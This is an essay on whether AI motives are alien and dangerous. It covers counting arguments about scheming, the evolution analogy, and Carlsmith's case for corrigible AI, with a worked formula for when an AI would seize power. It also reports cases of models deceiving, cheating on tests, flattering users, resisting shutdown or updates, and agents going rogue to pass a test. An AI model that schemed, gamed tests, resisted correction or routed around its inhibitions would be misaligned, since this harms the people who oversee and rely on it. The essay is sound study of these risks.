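He also describes three ways people might predict what a superintelligent agent will want. If its designers gave it a known goal, they could expect it to pursue that goal. If it were a copy of a human brain, they could expect it to share that person's motives. Even without knowing its final goal, they could expect it to pursue things that help with most goals, such as its own survival. A language model doesn't quite fit either of the first two cases, because its developers influence its goals without writing them, and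 it learns from human text instead of being copied from a human brain. How well people can predict its goals therefore depends on how reliably training produces them.

### A made-up space of twenty traits

Suppose, for illustration, that a mind can be described completely by twenty yes-or-no traits, such as whether it keeps promises or enjoys music. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible minds. If all humans share fifteen of these traits and differ in the other five, only 2⁵, or 32, of the possible minds have the human fifteen. That is 1 in 32,768, so a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unlike ours.

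But developers don't pick minds at random. If training independently gets each of the fifteen traits right with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all right is *p*¹⁵.

| Chance of getting each trait right | Chance of getting all fifteen right |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.003% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% |

The size of the space has no effect on these figures. Ten more traits that vary freely would raise the number of possible minds to over a billion without changing the table. But small chances of failure add up across traits. Training that is 95% reliable on each trait will get at least one wrong more often than not, and if a mind needed a hundred traits to be safe, 99% reliability on each would give only a 37% chance of getting them all right.

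This arithmetic may be too gloomy, because the traits might not be independent. If a model learns all fifteen from the same body of human writing, they might succeed or fail together, and the chance of getting them all right could be as high as 95% rather than 46%. The arithmetic also treats every trait as equally important. If the traits are independent and each is 95% reliable, there's an 83% chance that at most one is wrong. An error in the enjoyment of music would be no cause for worry, but if the system lacks concern for other people, the other fourteen traits may make it more pleasant without making it safe.

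### The dispute over counting arguments

Some people do use the number of possible minds to predict what training will probably produce. Carlsmith sets out such an argument about "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards, but a schemer could have almost any goal, since pretending to be well behaved would help with nearly all of them. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

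Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers. The network was trained on 992 questions, which leaves an enormous number of ways to answer the rest, nearly all of them wrong. The proportion that would get even half the new questions right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. If the counting argument were sound, the network would have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, but networks trained this way do answer new questions correctly.

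Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately training some to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. In one comparison, these networks scored below 53% on the new examples, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though many bad ones were nearby.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because manufacturers make them fair, but nobody has designed training to choose evenly among all possible networks. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

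Several commenters on the essay defended a modified form of counting. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones, so if we count weight settings, we should expect networks to learn addition after all. But a preference for simplicity might not favour good goals. One commenter observed that "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". If whatever happened to come next filled the gap, a capable enough system could still give the right answers in training to serve that random goal.

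Another commenter asked what the counting adds if the argument already rests on simplicity, and cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those few extra examples, but the agent learned the intended one.

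This is encouraging, but the researchers could see the agent run past the coin. Similarly, a network that has only memorised its sums fails on the first new question. A schemer, however, would keep giving good answers for as long as it thought this was useful, so ordinary tests might not expose it. Neural networks' success at generalising is good evidence that training doesn't select networks at random, but it's weaker evidence about goals that would produce the same behaviour in every test.

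*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a more basic objection, using a nineteenth-century puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Likewise, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose it. This is even more of a problem if, as Yampolskiy argues, there are infinitely many possible minds, because "most" of an infinite collection can mean different things depending on how we weight its members.

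A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the space by almost any reasonable measure. The post's author answered with a comparison to biology. Only a vanishing fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Legs are still common, because some kinds of selection reliably produce them. We don't know how hard it is to find a kind of training that just as reliably produces an AI that won't kill us.

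The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, which seems right. If friendly goals are rare among possible goals, developers can't expect to get them by luck, so training has to select for them. But the count doesn't measure how well training does this. Refuting an argument for scheming also doesn't show that scheming is rare, so Belrose and Pope's 0.1% figure for scheming needs positive evidence. They offer some, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly when an opportunity arose. But they leave the details for later work, and their reasons aren't strong enough to support so low a figure.

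### Whether networks arrive at similar concepts

Researchers can also compare trained networks to study what kinds of minds training produces. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. If networks with very different training group inputs in the same way, training may reach only a small part of the space of possible minds.

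Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are both shadows of the same reality, and a good enough model of either would have to represent that reality.

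To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and matching captions to language models, then checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

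*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Others doubt that the evidence is so strong. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains the worry that some of the apparent agreement comes from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows.

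The answer also depends on what counts as agreement. Two models might represent the same things as close neighbours but disagree about the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models' agreement about relations extends beyond close neighbours to the whole set of representations. But the tendency of more powerful models to converge was weaker when the distances had to match more exactly. Comparisons of video and text models showed the same pattern.

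Even a perfect match between representations wouldn't settle what they are about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots. Both descriptions fit the frog's behavior if nearly all the dots are flies. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the statistical methods behind the Platonic hypothesis can't resolve such questions, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to take into account how a system uses its representations in tasks.

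None of these comparisons between models shows that they resemble us. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people with a testable prediction that larger and more capable models should match human brain activity more closely if brains share the representation that models are converging on. A match would be less surprising for language models than for vision models, though, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

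Psychologists can compare concepts more simply by showing someone three objects and asking which is the odd one out. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Changde Du and colleagues gave this test to a language model and a model that also takes images. They collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 everyday objects and found a small set of 66 dimensions that explained the choices. Many of the dimensions were easy for people to interpret, and the models grouped objects much as people do, though the resemblance was not complete.

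In the same year, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with people using older psychological data on roughly a thousand items. The models sorted the items into broad categories much as people do, but their representations only weakly reflected which items people consider typical. Most people, for instance, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

These results are evidence against the idea that language models' concepts are wholly foreign to ours. They are much weaker evidence about the models' goals, since a mind can understand a value without holding it. But shared concepts would make an AI with different goals easier to instruct, and its goals easier to describe.

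### Davidson on minds nobody could understand

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought there was a limit to how foreign a mind could be. In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he asked what could count as evidence that a creature spoke a language if nobody could translate any of it.

Suppose a stranger makes the same sound whenever it rains. We might take it to mean "it's raining", but only if we assume that she notices the weather and usually says what she believes. To work out what people mean, we have to assume that they share many of our beliefs and that most of those beliefs are true. Without that assumption, her sounds could mean anything or nothing. If a creature were so different that the assumption never worked, we'd have no reason to think it was speaking.

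Davidson went further than saying that we couldn't recognise such a mind. He argued that we can't make sense of a set of beliefs that is largely true but impossible to translate, because our understanding of truth depends on being able to say, in our own language, what would make a sentence true. If he is right, the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking would be empty, and the space of possible minds would include no minds that think that way.

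Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could never understand the theory of relativity, but they'd be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. We might be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind. Davidson could answer that the nine-year-olds share a great many beliefs with physicists, so this isn't a case of total failure. Even so, Nagel's example makes it hard to believe that nothing exists beyond what we can understand.

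A language model is far from Davidson's extreme case, since it writes in our languages and we can usually tell what its sentences mean. But to interpret it, we still have to assume that it mostly says what it believes. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger talking about the rain, but less so for a system trained to say whatever scored well.

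## Natural selection and the argument from strange motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think an AI's friendly conversation is much evidence of what it wants. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training gives AI systems strange motives that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such motives would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. To explain how training could produce such motives, they compare it to natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who want many other things.

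### How a taste for sugar became a warning about AI

High-energy food helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so natural selection favoured those who sought it out. But SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that people came to like the sensation of sweetness, not the energy. They later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Soares makes the same point with Oreos and Doritos on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Pursuing the taste of sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, so their motive hardly mattered until they learned to make food that had the taste but wasn't healthy.

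Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI training. They think that when developers reward helpful answers, the AI acquires a mixture of drives that produces helpful answers in ordinary conditions, though something else would satisfy those drives better. Developers can't check which drives a model has just by looking inside it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* repeats the book's comparison with DNA. Nobody can read a person's DNA and predict how that person will behave, and engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights relate to its behavior.

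Joe Carlsmith wrote a long reply to the book in November 2025, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He reconstructs its argument roughly like this:

1. Current methods will give AIs a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What an AI with such drives wants most is a world that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.
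4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with current methods, it will take over and make the world basically worthless to people.

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if today's AIs act on their odd drives only in unusual situations, nearly every choice a superintelligence made would be an unusual one. It would have options that no human or AI has ever had, just as nearly everything in a modern supermarket would be unusual to a hunter-gatherer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. They quote Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, who warns that a system optimising for some variables will often push the others, including ones we care about, to extreme values.

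For example, an AI might have 100 acres to divide between wheat, which it values at 300 points an acre, and wildflowers, which it values at 299. Although it values the two almost equally, it gets the highest total by planting only wheat. Mathematicians have proved that problems of this kind, where each acre of a crop adds the same value and the limits are straight lines, always have a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. If each extra acre of wheat were worth a little less than the one before, the AI would plant some of both. Yudkowsky and Soares think that real problems usually resemble the first case closely enough for the pattern to hold.

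The argument could fail because training might not produce drives as strange as these, or because an AI might have strange drives and still be safe.

### Did evolution fail at alignment?

People clearly don't want to spread their genes above all else. In *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers*, Soares asks readers to imagine being killed and replaced by something that uses their atoms to promote their genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who valued genetic success for its own sake should be delighted by this offer, but hardly anyone would be.

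*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* looks at the results instead, and argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. If intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproducing, the essay reasons, we might expect to find traces, such as clever dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct or ruined cities built by early elephant relatives. The lack of such traces would be stronger evidence if many species had become that intelligent. The essay is right that humans have multiplied, but this doesn't conflict with Soares's point about what they want. For most of history, people had children because they wanted sex and were fond of babies, and those motives led to enough children until reliable contraception arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the fall in birth rates since then as the sort of change they fear.

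Natural selection was also limited in a way that AI developers aren't. It couldn't make people want genetic fitness directly, because nobody had the concept until recently. It could only attach pleasure to things the brain could already detect, such as sweetness. A language model learns what "honesty" means during pre-training, before anyone rewards it for being honest, so the reward can attach to a concept the model already has. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made this objection in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Carlsmith makes it too, but claims only that understanding human concepts early makes them more likely to shape an AI's motives.

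Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can understand friendliness without being friendly. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* gives the example of ChatGPT, which encouraged some users' delusions even though it would tell anyone who asked that doing this was harmful and unethical. They suggest that the model may lose access to that knowledge six hours into a conversation, or that it may be pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction, but they admit that they can only speculate.

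The example shows that knowing about a value isn't enough, but not that the knowledge has no effect on training, which would have to be true for the comparison with evolution to hold. Still, models also read a great deal in pre-training about passing exams and telling bosses what they want to hear, so rewarding answers that look honest could reinforce those ideas instead of honesty.

### Genes, brains and weights

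Natural selection also works more indirectly than AI training does. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that it can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, acts on every part of the network that determines behaviour. Evolution is therefore like training a procedure that then trains a network, so it's unsurprising that the network picks up habits nobody could predict from the original goal. Barnett and his colleagues think AI training is closer to how a person learns. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. That seems right about opinions, but some people in societies that condemned lending at interest still did it.

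Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates that each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for every step of evolution, assuming two adjustments a second and 20-year generations. Evolution doesn't supervise these adjustments or correct someone who starts learning the wrong thing. To repeat this failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose goals left out human values, give it about a billion times more opportunity to learn than the process supervising it, and then leave it alone. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a mistake from which other manufacturers can learn little.

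Pope also thinks people describe the human case wrongly. The usual worry about AI is that a system trained in one environment will behave differently when developers use it in another. But a modern person who loves ice cream has a brain that learned in a world with ice cream, not in the Stone Age. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same system, and he thinks the differences between them tell us little about how a trained AI will behave in a new environment.

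These objections seriously weaken the comparison as a forecast, so we shouldn't conclude from it that AI will drift as far from its training as humans have drifted from genetic fitness. But Pope's title goes too far if it suggests that we can learn nothing from a taste for sugar. People can also come to want the wrong thing within a single lifetime, when rewards shape them directly rather than through a genome. A student whose parents praise every good mark may come to want the marks, lose interest in the subject, and cheat if she gets the chance. Pope himself thinks that learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is, though he calls that a very low bar.

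*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding, where someone is at least trying to get a particular result. A breeder who wants gentle dogs keeps the gentle ones, and generally succeeds. Breeders have also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for a look and the breathing problems came with it. I expect roughly this mixture from AI training, with developers getting much of what they select for along with side effects they didn't check for.

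### Six kinds of bad behaviour

The book's supplement doesn't rely on evolution alone. It lists six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares consider just what their theory predicts:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
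- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, for instance by returning the answer a test expected without solving the problem.
- xAI's Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began flattering its users excessively after an update.
- Several chatbots drew users into delusion, and in some cases towards suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since Hitler was human and people flatter, blackmail and cheat in school. They say the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien ones, and that the behaviour is rare.

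They have a point about the six cases, but the supplement contains stranger ones. Two chatbots left to talk to each other can drift into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other language models considered delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling *Minecraft* players into a small box to "protect" them. These are hard to call typically human, but it's also hard to see a dangerous desire in most of them. A system can produce gibberish without wanting anything odd. The *Minecraft* case is more worrying because the model pursued a good aim in a way nobody would have asked for.

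"Human drives" can also be made to explain almost any misbehaviour, since people have done nearly everything. And human drives aren't necessarily safe. One commenter on the essay thought a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, since people have selfish preferences that others don't share, and called the question of alien preferences a red herring.

### Could anything refute the theory?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a more serious charge in their title, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that weren't in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of kindness because developers trained the models to appear friendly. A model can play a kind assistant without being kind, just as it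 can play a sea captain without becoming one. Barnett and colleagues object that bad behaviour then supports the theory, while good behaviour doesn't count against it. By the same reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

We know a great deal about people who bring cookies to work, and very few are poisoners, so we don't suspect the colleague. Experience with chatbots should count in the same way, but it mostly comes from situations where an AI had little to gain by turning on anyone, so it supports trust in ordinary use more than trust in a system that could seize power. Carlsmith takes a similar middle position. He complains that worried people treat an incident like the threats from "Sydney", Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of such incidents as evidence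 that it's easy.

Part of the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can be tested. The book tells readers to look at edge cases, where an AI that wants to help should behave differently from one whose drives merely coincide with helping. If models kept behaving well as researchers put them into stranger situations, the theory would be less plausible. But nobody can safely test the prediction about superintelligence in advance. Commenters on Barnett and colleagues' essay defended arguments that can't be tested this way, since some failures might not appear until a system is capable enough to produce them. That's reasonable, but without such a test the conclusion can't be more certain than the reasoning behind it, and the comparison with evolution doesn't justify the near-certainty of the book's title.

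Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's claim that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after, and say that a method tested only in the first period must work on the first try in the second. The critics expect a long period in between. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily, but it can't conquer the world. AIs in that middle range would make mistakes that people could study and correct. The book's supplement compares AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. The critics point out that nobody has any evidence about dragons. But correcting AIs gradually requires people to see their mistakes, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity would try not to make any.

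The dispute also involves evolution, because human abilities grew rapidly after a very slow start. Pope attributes the jump to culture. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns disappears at death. He estimates that once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already use most of their computing power to train the model itself, so they can't get a comparable jump by preserving learning that used to be lost. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if AIs take over AI research or gather their own training data. He considers the second riskier because a model that keeps choosing its own data could gradually move away from human values.

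### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith takes seriously the idea that AI motives are strange. He notes that researchers often find recognisable human concepts inside models, though researchers may be most likely to find the concepts they recognise. He also thinks fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over to many new situations. But some models' private reasoning gives him a creepy impression of a "strange, alien mind", and he finds it plausible that a full understanding of today's systems would confirm that impression. In his main reply, he therefore grants that the motives are strange and asks why this should be fatal.

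Carlsmith agrees that it would be fatal in what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people trust to reshape the whole future according to its own values and that accepts no correction. Such an AI resembles the farmer with 100 acres, except that the farm is everything within reach and the neglected wildflowers might be us. A small error in its values could mean losing nearly everything. Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument, along with the claim that current methods can't get an AI's values exactly right.

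But he doesn't think anyone should try to build a sovereign. He would rather have a corrigible AI, which has imperfect motives but follows instructions, accepts shutdown or changes to its values, and doesn't seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares also think this would be the better near-term aim, but they expect the attempt to fail.

The difference matters because an AI with perfect values might take over too. If it wanted exactly what we want and could easily run the world better than we do, it would have a reason to push us aside. Carlsmith wants AIs that don't take over, so he needs something other than a better long-term goal. He turns to what philosophers call non-consequentialist motives, which concern the action itself rather than its results. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie today even if her honesty will lead her to tell five lies next week, because she isn't trying to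 minimise the number of lies told, even by herself.

An instruction-following AI would work the same way. Before each action, it would check whether the action followed its instructions, and refuse if it didn't. It would let people shut it down even though it could follow no more instructions afterwards. If someone told it to run a business for ten years, it would pursue profits for ten years, but only because the instruction required it. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who works hard to save children because that's what virtue requires.

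### When seizing power would pay

Carlsmith uses four quantities to describe an AI's incentive to go rogue. Satisfaction is how content it is with its best option other than going rogue. Inhibition is how averse it is to the actions that going rogue would require. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt, and ambition is how much it wants the power that success would bring.

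He doesn't give numbers, but some invented ones show how the quantities interact. Suppose success is worth 10 to an AI, failure costs it 5, its inhibition counts for 2, and the best peaceful option is worth 1. With a chance of success *p*, seizing power scores

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) − 2.

At a 10% chance of success this comes to −5.5, so the AI chooses peace. At 99% it comes to 7.85, and an AI with the same motives tries to take over. The two options have equal value when *p* is about 53%. In the table, failure always subtracts 5 and the peaceful option is always worth 1.

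| AI | Chance of success | Gain from power | Inhibition | Score for seizing power | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 10 | 2 | −5.5 | Peace |
| Powerful | 99% | 10 | 2 | 7.85 | Seize power |
| Powerful, mildly ambitious | 99% | 2 | 2 | −0.07 | Peace |
| Powerful, strongly inhibited | 99% | 10 | 9 | 0.85 | Peace |
| Powerful, with a route its inhibition doesn't cover | 99% | 10 | 0 | 9.85 | Seize power |

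The mildly ambitious AI is relevant to a step in the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it can always do slightly better by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith doubts that they have shown that AIs will have so many preferences, since an AI could, for example, be fixated on one odd version of reward. Even if an AI would gain something from power, the gain has to outweigh everything else it cares about. With a gain of 2 and no inhibition, our powerful AI would score 1.93 and choose to take over, but an inhibition of 2 would stop it. The book's conclusion follows if taking over has almost no downside for the AI, which Carlsmith thinks is a poor assumption about AIs of intermediate ability.

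He takes more seriously the possibility that companies will make AIs ambitious on purpose, because customers will want systems that pursue results over months or years. But a customer who wants profits over a decade isn't asking for an AI that cares about the whole universe forever. Many useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, need hardly any long-term ambition.

The formula also shows why Carlsmith doesn't rely on motives alone. Developers can reduce *p* by limiting what an AI has access to, which he calls option control, or they can make the peaceful option more attractive. If that option were worth 8, even the powerful AI in the second row would choose it. But option control becomes harder as AI becomes more capable, and a superintelligence might find a route that was nearly certain to work and that nobody had thought to close.

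### Cats, honesty and "schmonesty"

A corrigible AI's refusals have to work in the situations it meets, but they don't have to work exactly as a human's would. Carlsmith compares them to software that recognises cats in photographs. Researchers can fool these programs with adversarial examples, pictures altered in ways that wouldn't fool a person, so the programs evidently don't see cats as we do. They are still reliable enough for many uses, including on photographs unlike those they were trained on.

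He then imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts will differ in some cases, but schmonesty might still rule out every lie that matters for keeping the AI safe. Human concepts vary too. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical counts as lying, but we could still trust both of them with the office accounts.

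A flaw in an AI's concept matters more when the AI searches for whatever best fits the concept than when it only recognises examples. A program needs only a rough grasp of what cats look like to recognise one, but if it searched for the most cat-like image possible, a small flaw in its concept could lead it to something that no one would call a cat. Carlsmith thinks honesty in a corrigible AI would be more like recognition. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available. On the imaginary farm, this would mean forbidding the AI to plough up the last 20 acres instead of hoping that it values flowers highly enough.

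Carlsmith partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. An AI might behave well in tests so that its owners will trust it, which a cat recogniser doesn't do. He also says the standard must be far higher for a system that could destroy the world. A company can check a cat recogniser on a million new photographs, but it can't give an AI a million real chances to take over and see how often it refuses. It has to use artificial chances, which a clever AI may recognise as fake.

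Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence's situation will be unlike anything in its training. Carlsmith replies that the change needn't be so abrupt. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at the new level, and then give it more freedom without making it smarter. The plan is sensible, but it would work only if companies were patient enough to follow it and good enough at removing the dangerous options.

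### Ways around a refusal

The last row of the table illustrates what researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If developers make an AI unwilling to lie but it still has a strong reason to seek power, it may find a plan that involves no lies, perhaps by misleading people with true statements. Developers can forbid that as well, but the AI will then look for the next gap, and a superintelligence with thousands of routes to power needs only one that its inhibitions don't cover. This problem would exist even if the AI's sense of right and wrong were perfectly human, since human lawyers and tax advisers find permitted routes to forbidden results all the time.

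Developers also have to give each refusal the right weight. If it's too weak, the AI will override it when the gain is large enough. If it's too strong, the AI may become so cautious about breaking the rule that it's no longer useful, like an accountant who won't sign anything in case it contains an error. Carlsmith doesn't think absolute prohibitions are a good answer. An AI's understanding of the world might also change so much that its old concept of lying no longer clearly applied to anything.

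Yudkowsky has a more theoretical reason to expect the refusals to give way. He argues that powerful agents will tend to pursue one consistent goal, because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. But a person who won't lie now, whatever happens later, doesn't have circular preferences. Her aims can be consistent at each moment and still change over time. Carlsmith adds that the losses from such swaps may be too small to matter, since charm and energy seem to help people succeed much more than perfectly consistent preferences do.

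He's more worried about a simpler version of the objection. An AI that mustn't break the law will find it harder to make money, so any strong drive to make money conflicts with that rule. He also takes seriously the possibility that an advanced mind would simply tend to want independence, so developers who wanted an obedient one would always be working against that tendency.

None of these problems depends on the AI being alien, but strangeness makes them worse. If we knew that an AI understood honesty as people do, we could predict fairly well what it would refuse to do in a new situation. If it had schmonesty instead, we would have to test it to find out. Carlsmith concedes this, and says that if strange motives turn out to be the normal result of current methods, the situation is "extremely scary". He would accept some risk of this kind with earlier systems, and use their help to find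 another way of building superintelligence. He published the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, and was speaking only for himself.

In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of goals that seemed especially alien. He said that models that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, but warned that this could change fast. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits his description. OpenAI's agents went rogue, but apparently to pass a test, which is a familiar human motive.

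The attack is less encouraging for the rest of his argument. He hoped that future AIs would follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, and that this would be enough to get a great deal of safe work from them. But the agents' inhibitions were too weak to keep them to their task, and option control also failed. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that cheating for a score was among the risks they considered most plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a test score is a proxy for doing the task, as sweetness is a proxy for nutrition.

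## The monster behind the mask and the persona selection model

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a chatbot's kindness may be only an act. A popular cartoon illustrates this suspicion by drawing a language model as a monster with a smiley-face mask. The monster is a shoggoth, a shapeless mass of bubbles whose eyes keep forming and dissolving, from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*.

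Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* dates the earliest known version of the meme to 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Someone on Twitter had written that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and had therefore modified it "to be understandable". A user called @TetraspaceWest replied with a drawing of GPT-3 as a shoggoth, next to GPT-3 after training on human preferences, drawn as the same shoggoth with a smiley face attached. On 5 February 2023, @anthrupad posted a version that labelled the monster's body as pre-training and the training on human preferences as the "cherry on top". Elon Musk posted a shoggoth later that month, and it got 72,000 likes before he deleted it.

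### Strangeness and hidden aims

The cartoon combines two claims that people often accept or reject together. The first is that the network beneath the friendly manner is unlike a human mind. The second is that something in the network has its own aims and uses the friendly manner to pursue them.

The first claim has good support. Unlike a human programmer, a chatbot can write a whole program from the first line to the last without getting tired, then start its next session with no memory of it. In an online discussion, one writer bet that a language model trained on an alien civilisation's texts would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us. Another replied that only a model trained on human writing could predict what a person would do in a moral dilemma. Both could be right, since the first writer was thinking mainly about how the systems work and the second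 about what they have learned.

The second claim, like any claim about hidden aims, needs its own evidence. Researchers would also have to show that the aim belongs to the network and not to the character it is playing.

### A network that writes characters

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic instead compare a language model to an author who has learned to write a huge number of characters, or "personas". They say the idea isn't new and credit several earlier writers.

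Pre-training teaches the network to write characters because good prediction requires it. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A network can't continue this story well unless it keeps track of what each of them knows and wants. To turn the network into a chatbot, developers give it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and have it write the Assistant's lines. Post-training then changes those lines. According to the persona selection model, it does this by refining the Assistant character, and the user is talking to that character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, which makes sense even though Hamlet isn't real.

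The model predicts the effects of training in three steps:

1. After pre-training, the network could continue the conversation with many different Assistants, some more probable than others.
2. Each training example acts as evidence about which one is speaking. Characters who would probably give that answer to that request become more probable, and the others become less so.
3. The Assistant's answers to all other questions then come from the new mixture of characters.

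Anyone who wants to know what an example will teach should therefore ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only three possible Assistants, and training rewards an answer containing a security flaw the user didn't ask for. We update each Assistant's probability by multiplying it by the chance that this Assistant would add such a flaw, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

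| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

Two examples are enough to make the malicious character the most probable, and that character will also behave maliciously on subjects unrelated to code. If the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps to test a security scanner, all three characters would have supplied one about equally often, so their probabilities would hardly have changed.

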